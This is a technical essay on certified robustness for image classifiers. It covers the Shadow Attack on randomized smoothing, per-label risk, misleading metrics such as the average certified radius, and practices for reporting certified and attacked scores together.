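A certificate for a new image's predicted labels does not show that the labels are correct, and an attacker can exploit an operator who assumes it does. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduced the Shadow Attack, which searches for an altered image that looks natural, receives a wrong label and has a large certified radius.

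The attack does not limit the norm of the perturbation. Instead, it maximizes

confidence in the wrong label − colour penalty − roughness penalty − channel penalty

The colour penalty discourages large overall shifts in each colour channel, the roughness penalty discourages sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and the channel penalty keeps the changes to red, green and blue similar. Together they produce a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas, like a faint shadow, that people may hardly notice even though its norm is large.

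When the target is a smoothed classifier, the attack averages the confidence over 400 noisy copies of the image. If nearly all the copies receive the same wrong label, that label gets a large certified radius. In one example, a smoothed ImageNet classifier labels a black swan as a hook and gives that label a strong certificate.

The full version of the attack found an adversarial example for every validation image on which the smoothed classifier did not abstain. A version that could only make areas lighter or darker succeeded on 98.5%. The table gives the average certified radii before and after the attack.

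| Dataset | Noise level σ | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues claim that the attacked images have larger radii on average in every setting, but their figures contradict this for ImageNet at the two higher noise levels. To save computing time, they tried only ten of the wrong labels for each ImageNet image, so a fuller search might find larger radii. They also applied the attack to CROWN-IBP, a defense that computes bounds layer by layer, so the problem is not specific to smoothing.

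These attacks are consistent with the smoothing theorem. Suppose the original image is labeled "swan" with radius R and the altered one "hook" with radius R′. No image can have both labels, so the certified regions cannot overlap, and the two images must be at least R + R′ apart. With the average CIFAR-10 radii at σ = 0.5, that minimum is 0.47 + 0.65 = 1.12. Both certificates are true because the attacker's change is larger than either one covers.

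A stable label is not necessarily correct. Cullen and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that ignores its input and outputs the same label 75% of the time. With σ = 0.5, the smoothed version certifies that label at a radius of 0.34 for every image.

The Shadow Attack does not affect the published scores of MultiGuard and PatchDEMUX, because when measuring certified recall on a test set, the evaluator starts from clean images and counts only true labels. The attack is a risk for operators who use certificates to decide which incoming images to trust.

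The averages and standard deviations that Ghiasi and colleagues report allow a rough test of whether a small radius could warn an operator of an attack, assuming the radii are normally distributed. At σ = 0.5, a rule that flags every radius below 0.5 would flag about 31% of natural ImageNet images and about 74% of attacked ones. On CIFAR-10, the rule would mislead the operator, because it would flag about 55% of natural images but only 14% of attacked ones.

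Cullen and colleagues likewise regard a small radius as only a heuristic sign of an attack. They consider a missing certificate the only reliable signal, though even that does not prove an attack. An operator could send images without a certificate to a person for review. But the certificate-guided attack that Cullen and colleagues published in 2024 searches for altered images that have a certificate of their own, because an image without one would probably prompt an inspection.

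That attack relies on the certified radii, so its inventors advise operators to keep certificates secret. Secrecy would not stop an attacker who has a copy of the model and can compute the radii.

Ghiasi and colleagues tested single-label classifiers, but the same approach should work against MultiGuard. The attacker would make the base classifier output the same wrong labels on nearly every noisy copy of the image. If the attack removes "person" from the output and all k predicted labels pass certification, the certificate guarantees that "person" is also missing from the output for every nearby image.

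### Errors that averages hide

In the scores of both MultiGuard and PatchDEMUX, a missed pedestrian counts the same as a missed chair. MultiGuard's certificate also leaves open which true labels survive. Suppose that a photograph has d true labels, that e of them are certified, and that missing each label has a known cost. The certificate then guarantees only that

cost of missed labels ≤ sum of the d − e highest costs

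If a certificate guarantees that a classifier will predict at least two of an image's three true labels, "person", "bicycle" and "dog", recall on that image is at least 2/3. But the missed label could be "person". If missing these labels is given harm weights of 100, 50 and 1 respectively, "person" accounts for about two thirds of the total weight.

An operator who cares about one label can certify it alone, but this loses the larger certified radius that can come from considering true labels jointly. In the earlier example with k = 1, the radius was 0.07σ for "person" alone and 1.09σ for "person" or "bicycle".

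A useful compromise might be to certify a group of labels that call for the same response. If a car brakes for both people and bicycles, it may be enough to certify that at least one of the two labels remains in the prediction, and the larger radius applies. This would not help a system that must identify exactly what is in front of it.

Collective certificates have a similar limitation. In the earlier example with the dog, the bicycle and the people, location-aware certification raised certified recall, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who only wants to hide the people and puts the patch near the top. When an attacker targets a single label, the relevant result is that label's separate certificate.

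Similarly, in content moderation, if a picture has five true labels and the attacker removes only the one for prohibited content, recall is still 80%, but the attack has fully succeeded. A false "chair" label may be harmless, but a false label for prohibited content could get an innocent user's picture removed.

Averages can also hide differences between classes that the defense itself creates. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) measured the per-class accuracy of smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers with no attacker present. They trained each base classifier with the same noise level they used for smoothing.

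| Noise level σ | Accuracy, worst class | Accuracy, best class | Average certified radius, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 1.07 |

As the noise increased, the average radius of the correct answers tripled, and the gap between the best and worst classes doubled from 26 to 52 points. At σ = 1, the classifier recognized 68% of ships but only 22% of cats.

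Mohapatra and colleagues explain this by the shape of the region that each class occupies among all possible images. If other classes surround a small region, adding noise moves many copies of an image out of it, and a neighbouring class gets the most votes. They prove that regions of certain shapes shrink when the noise is strong enough, and that training on noisy images does not necessarily prevent the shrinking.

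These figures may not carry over to MultiGuard, because its images are larger and its classifiers output several labels. The same noise hides more of a small image than of a large one, where many pixels show the same object. But a multi-label classifier could well have the same problem with rare or small objects, and MultiGuard's published averages would not show it. An operator would need certified recall for each important label, as well as recall without an attack.

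### What each method contributes to an estimate of risk

Attack evaluations also assume a threat model, as supporters of certificates can point out. If an evaluator searches only for perturbations with an l2 norm of at most 0.5, the attacked score is as uninformative about a covered stop sign as the certified score. Gilmer and colleagues direct much of their criticism at the usual attacked scores, which measure performance under the same small perturbations.

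Attacks are more flexible than proofs because a proof requires a mathematical description of every permitted change, while a test requires only an altered input. An evaluator can put a bag over a sign, crop a video or print a larger patch, and run the classifier. Any failure is real, even if nobody could define the full set of similar changes. However, the evaluator learns little about untried changes when the classifier succeeds.

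Both kinds of result can contribute to an estimate of risk, which has the form

risk = Σ (how often attackers use a method) × (how often it succeeds) × (average cost of a success)

where the sum runs over the methods available to attackers. For methods within its threat model, a certificate puts an upper limit on the second factor, provided that the images in use resemble the test images. A successful attack shows that a method works against the system tested, and the share of inputs on which it works is a lower limit on the success rate of the best attack of that kind. A failed attack sets neither limit. The first and third factors have to come from elsewhere, such as records of past abuse or an analysis of what happens when the system misses a pedestrian.

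Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection can improve security, but argue that a certificate may also make users complacent and draw attention away from other measures. They support this mainly by comparing certification with differential privacy, a method for protecting personal data whose formal guarantees companies can use as advertising. The comparison makes the concern plausible, but it does not show how often certificates mislead the people who rely on them.

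The benefit of partial protection also depends on how attackers respond to it. Suppose 10% of attackers use faint noise, which works 90% of the time, and the rest use patches larger than the defense covers, which work 80% of the time. Overall, 81% of attacks succeed. A certificate that limits the success rate of faint noise to 30% would reduce the overall rate to at most 75%. But if the noise attackers switched to these patches, the overall rate would be 80%, almost the same as before.

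Now suppose that guards notice nine out of ten large patches in time, so that these work only 8% of the time. The certificate then lowers the success rate across all attacks from about 16% to about 10%, or to 8% if every attacker switches to large patches. It therefore prevents up to half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, although it made almost no difference when no guards were watching.

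## How to report certified and attacked results together

A report on a multi-label classifier should give the certified, attacked and clean scores for the same images, classifier, metric and threat model. Otherwise, the worst-case score may not lie between the certified and attacked scores.

It is easy to use different classifiers for certification and attack by accident. Zhang and Frank are unusual in publishing both certified and attacked radii, but their best certified radii come from a model smoothed with σ = 0.75, and they attacked a model smoothed with σ = 0.5. The typical ratio of about 3.5 between the two radii therefore does not apply to the model with the best certified results.

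### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator tests a multi-label classifier with a threshold rule on 100 images that have 250 true labels in total. Without an attack, the classifier finds 220 of these labels and outputs 20 false ones. The certificate guarantees that the output will contain at least 110 true labels and at most 165 false ones under any permitted attack.

The evaluator then runs two attacks, each of which produces one altered version of every image. The classifier outputs 160 true labels and 40 false ones under the attack on recall, and 195 true labels and 65 false ones under the attack on precision.

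| | No attack | Strongest attack | Certified | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels in the output | 220 | 160 | at least 110 | 50 |
| Recall | 88% | 64% | 44% | 20 points |
| False labels in the output | 20 | 65 | at most 165 | 100 |
| Precision | 92% | 75% | 40% | 35 points |

Worst-case recall lies between 44% and 64%. Of the 250 true labels, the certificate guarantees 110, and the classifier misses 90 under attack, including 30 that it also misses without an attack. The other 50 are undecided. The evaluator must count the 90 missed labels on one altered version of each image, because adding up the misses from separate attacks on each label can give a lower recall than any single attack achieves.

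Precision needs its own attack, because the attack on recall adds few false labels and so lowers precision only to 160/200, or 80%. An attack aimed at precision lowers it to 75%. The certified precision is 110/(110 + 165), or 40%, so worst-case precision lies between 40% and 75%.

The evaluator should publish the counts as well as the percentages, because readers need the counts to calculate the attacked F1. Combining the certified precision and recall gives a valid certified F1 of 42%, since F1 never falls when precision or recall rises. Combining the attacked precision and recall gives 69%, but neither attack achieved that. The attack on recall gives an F1 of 71% and the attack on precision gives 76%, so the attacked F1 is the lower figure, 71%.

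Readers also need the attack's compute budget, including the number of steps, random starts and runs of the network. A score at half the budget is useful too. If recall was 70% after 500 steps and 64% after 1,000, more steps would probably lower it further.

For a smoothed classifier, the evaluator should state the certificate's failure probability and whether it applies to each image or to the whole test set. Jia and colleagues allow a failure probability of 0.001 per image, so the chance of at least one false bound in 100 images could be almost 10%. A reader who saw only "99.9% confidence" might think that chance was 0.1%.

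### Choices that make scores incomparable

Under the top-k rule, the value of k limits precision. Jia and colleagues use k = 10 on MS-COCO, where images have 2.9 objects on average, so even a perfect classifier would have a precision of at most 29%. On an image with three true labels, that classifier's F1 would be at most 6/13, or 46%. A certified precision of 20% would be close to the maximum in this setting but poor for a classifier that uses a threshold. The evaluator should report the highest possible score next to the certified one.

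Under the threshold rule, the threshold is part of the classifier. Without an attack, PatchDEMUX's defended vision transformer has a precision of 99.2% at 50% recall. Its certified precision is 56.0% at 50% certified recall. These two figures come from different classifiers, because reaching 50% certified recall requires a lower threshold, so the 43-point difference does not measure the loss for either one. The earlier workshop paper on PatchDEMUX makes a fairer comparison by fixing the threshold. Certified precision is then about 45 points below precision without an attack, and certified recall is about 23 points below the corresponding recall.

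Average precision covers many thresholds, so measuring it under attack takes a lot of computation. Jacob and colleagues list 45 thresholds for the vision transformer and then search for more near the recall levels in their tables. They can certify all of them from the same masked images, but an attacker would target the threshold the system uses, so a full attacked curve could require 45 attacks on each image. Attacking the classifier only at the threshold planned for deployment, and reporting the certified scores for that threshold, takes much less computation.

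PatchDEMUX's average precision also leaves out the part of the curve below 25% recall. Jacob and colleagues explain that the thresholds there are so high that rounding errors appear. Precision is usually highest at low recall, so leaving this part out lowers the scores of imperfect classifiers, especially their certified scores.

If certified precision stays between 95.7% and 100% in the missing part of the curve, certified average precision over the whole curve would be about 58 instead of 44.9. The defended classifier's score without an attack would be about 89 instead of 85.3. The difference between the two scores would shrink from 40 points to about 30, although the classifier and the certificate would be the same.

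The method of averaging can matter as much. Suppose one image has a single true label, which is certified, and another has nine, of which three are certified. Certified recall is 40% (4/10) if the labels are pooled over both images, but 67% if recall is computed for each image and then averaged. PatchDEMUX pools and MultiGuard averages over images, so the two would give different numbers for the same certificates.

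When a classifier uses thresholds, an attack can remove every label from its output for an image. Precision on that image is then 0/0, and the average over images depends on whether the evaluator counts this as 0, counts it as 1 or leaves the image out. Pooling the counts across images avoids the problem unless the output is empty for every image. If the evaluator publishes the counts for each image, readers can calculate precision either way.

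Scores that cover only the certified inputs can make a method look much better than it is. Zhang and Frank report that at a radius of 0.15, every prediction certified by one of their weaker methods was correct, but that method certified only 2% of the inputs. They publish both figures, and the second is essential for interpreting the first. Certified precision would be similarly misleading if the evaluator left out images on which no label passed.

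Small samples limit what an evaluator can report about individual labels. Jia and colleagues used 500 images from each dataset, which is enough for an overall average. But 500 MS-COCO images average 2.9 objects each, spread over 80 possible labels, so each label has about 18 examples on average and rare labels have fewer. With 18 examples, the standard error of a label's recall can be as large as 12 percentage points. An evaluator can sample images so that each important label appears often enough, much as Zhang and Frank chose ten images of every digit, but then needs to reweight the overall score to reflect how common the labels are.

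It is better to compute certified and attacked scores on the same sample, because chance differences between samples can distort the gap between the scores. If the attacked sample happens to contain harder images, attacked recall could be lower than certified recall even though both results are correct. On a shared sample, attacked recall is at least as high as certified recall for every image if the certificate is sound.

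### Why one average is not enough

Many studies of randomized smoothing summarize robustness with the average certified radius. This is the mean certified radius over all test images, counting the radius as zero for images the classifier gets wrong. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) show in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a useless classifier can score higher on this metric than a good one.

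Their example is a test set with two equally common classes and σ = 1. A useless classifier always outputs the first class, so it is right on half the images, and every noisy copy gives the same answer. A better classifier is right on all the images and gives the correct answer on 90% of the noisy copies of each one. The average certified radii depend on the number of noisy copies:

| Noisy copies per image | Useless classifier | Better classifier |
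|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The useless classifier still has the higher average radius with more than 200 copies. Its radius on the images it gets right has no upper limit as the number of copies grows, whereas the better classifier's radius cannot exceed 1.28. With 100,000 copies, the useless classifier has a certified accuracy of 50% at both radius 1 and radius 2, while the better one drops from 100% to 0%. A curve of certified accuracy against radius shows this trade-off, but the average radius does not.

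Improvements on easy images raise the average certified radius far more than improvements on hard ones. When the correct label's share of the votes rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the radius grows from 2.3σ to about 3σ. An image whose share is below 0.5 adds nothing to the average, so raising its share from 0.2 to 0.4 has no effect.

To test whether researchers could exploit this, Sun and colleagues designed a training method that discards hard images and concentrates on easy ones. The table compares it with ordinary training on noisy images. Both networks use σ = 1 on CIFAR-10, and the last four columns give certified accuracy.

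| Training method | Average radius | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with noise | 0.534 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% |
| Concentrating on easy images | 0.844 | 42.0% | 36.5% | 31.1% | 20.6% |

The new method has a much larger average radius and is clearly better at large radii, but it is almost 10 points worse without an attack. An operator who expects only small perturbations would gain nothing from it. This problem affects published rankings. Sun and colleagues found ten papers at leading conferences that adapted the base model and claimed the best results so far, and seven of them based that claim on the average radius alone.

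One recommendation is to report certified accuracy at several radii, using the best noise level for each. This is a fair way to compare training methods, but the resulting curve does not describe any single classifier. With ordinary training, the best accuracy is 81.3% at radius 0, with σ = 0.25, and 6.0% at radius 2, with σ = 1. No classifier in the comparison achieves both, because the one with σ = 0.25 certifies nothing at radius 2 and the one with σ = 1 has an accuracy of only 51.5% at radius 0. A report on a deployed system should use one noise level for the whole curve.

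They also recommend publishing the distribution of the correct label's vote share, estimated from many noisy copies. For MultiGuard, the equivalent would be the number of votes for every label on every image. These counts do not depend on R, k or the allowed failure probability, so readers could calculate the certified scores for any values of these. Readers could also apply a better theorem later without running the network again.

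The evaluator should plot the attacked scores as a curve over the same radii as the certified scores. An altered image found at a radius of 0.25 is also permitted at 0.5, so the evaluator can reuse it there and keep whichever result is worse. This ensures that attacked recall never rises with the radius.

Curves over patch size need more care because PatchDEMUX's masks grow with the assumed patch, so each point on its published curve describes a different defense. Such a curve helps a designer choose the masks. To describe a finished system, an evaluator would keep the masks fixed and vary only the attacker's patch. Attacks can then show whether performance falls gradually or collapses once the patch exceeds the size the certificate covers.

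A report also needs a table of clean, attacked and certified recall for each important label, because overall averages can hide labels with low recall. For MultiGuard, the evaluator would have to certify each of these labels separately.

### Existing guidance

The verification competition VNN-COMP already has a suitable format. Each program must report that a property holds, that it is violated, or that the answer is unknown. Kaulen and colleagues describe the 2025 scoring rules, which give 10 points for correctly reporting "holds" or "violated", give none for "unknown", and deduct 150 for a wrong answer. One wrong answer therefore cancels 15 correct ones, which discourages guessing.

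When two programs disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply an input that proves it. The organizers run the network on that input themselves and ignore the program's reported output, because some reported outputs were missing or did not match. Each problem has a time limit, and all programs run on hardware of equal cost.

An evaluator of multi-label classifiers can adopt most of this by publishing the altered images and stating the time limits. The 110 guaranteed, 90 missing and 50 undecided labels in the worked example correspond to the competition's three answers. But the competition judges each property separately, so it has no rule about which labels a single altered image must remove together.

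*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends testing defenses against strong adaptive attacks because better attacks have broken so many published defenses. The same passage lists randomized smoothing and formal verification among the most promising defenses, but does not exempt them from this advice. Its reason for the advice applies less to certified scores, which better attacks cannot lower.

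Standard attacks make results easier to compare. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks single-label image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed package of attacks. A fixed package prevents researchers from choosing a weak attack for their own defense, but its designers could not adapt it to every voting or masking scheme. In tests by Cullen and colleagues, for example, AutoAttack produced much larger perturbations than the attack designed for smoothed classifiers. A standard attack is therefore a useful addition to an adaptive one but cannot replace it.

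### What an attack on a certified defense costs

A practical objection is that certified defenses are too slow to attack. PatchDEMUX takes a median of 5.7 seconds per image, so a 1,000-step attack that ran the whole defense at each step would take more than an hour and a half per image. Attacking all 41,000 test images would take over seven years on one processor.

The patch attack described earlier avoids most of this computing time because the evaluator runs the full defense only to check the final patch. It takes about 19 minutes per patch position, not counting gradient calculations. Jacob and colleagues measured speed on one image at a time, and processing the 36 masked copies together would probably be faster.

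Certification also takes a lot of computation. With 666 pairs of masks per image, certifying 41,000 images takes about 27 million runs of the network. An attack with 1,000 steps and 36 masked copies takes 36,000 runs per patch position. If calculating gradients triples the computation per run, the computation used for certification could instead attack about 250 images at one patch position each. This is a small share of the test set, but enough to estimate recall under this attack with a standard error of about 3 points.

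The evaluator could also speed up the defense by using 16 masks instead of 36. The median time then falls to 1.9 seconds, and average precision falls by at most 2 points, both with and without certification. The attacked score would apply only to the 16-mask version, so the certified score would have to come from that version too.

MultiGuard takes less computation to attack. An attack on all 500 images would take 6.4 million gradient calculations, with 100 steps per image and 128 noisy copies per step. That many copies was enough for Salman and colleagues on CIFAR-10, but larger images might need more.

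The cost objection is therefore convincing against attacking every image in every patch position, but not against attacking a sample.

An evaluator who attacks only a sample can still get an upper bound for the whole test set by using the clean results for the other images. Suppose that in the worked example the evaluator attacks 40 of the 100 images, and the attacks remove 24 of the 220 true labels that the classifier found without them. Recall over all 100 images is then 196/250, which proves that worst-case recall is at most 78.4%. If the 40 images were a random sample, the evaluator can also estimate that attacking all 100 would remove about 60 labels and reduce recall to about 64%.

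### When a certificate alone is enough

Whether an attack is worth running depends on what the score has to show. The table shows how four possible requirements apply to the recall in the worked example.

| Required recall | Result on the test set | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Met | The certificate guarantees 44% |
| 60% | Undecided | The worst case is between 44% and 64% |
| 70% | Not met | An attack lowers recall to 64% |
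| 90% | Not met | Recall is only 88% without an attack |

If the requirement is 40% recall, the certificate is enough to show that the classifier meets it on these images, provided the software computes it correctly. The operator also needs some margin for new images. With 100 test images, the standard error of certified recall could be around 5 points, so a result of 44% is not strong evidence that certified recall on similar images is above 40%. With 41,000 images, the sampling error would be small enough to ignore.

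To meet a 60% requirement, the classifier must keep at least 150 of the 250 labels. An attack that removed 11 more labels would show that it fails, while a better certificate would have to cover 40 more to show that it passes. It makes sense to try a stronger attack first, concentrating on images with undecided labels. If that attack doesn't remove enough labels, the operator needs a tighter proof or a different defense.

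Attacks on a sample are also worthwhile when an operator must choose between two defenses whose intervals overlap. The operator should attack both defenses on the same images and with similar effort, since a weak attack on one would make that defense look more robust than it is.

Researchers who publish a defense do not know what their readers will require. A certified recall of 44% may satisfy some readers but leave others unable to judge the defense, so a paper is more useful if it also reports the results of attacks on a few hundred images. For PatchDEMUX, adding these attacks would roughly double the computation needed for the evaluation.
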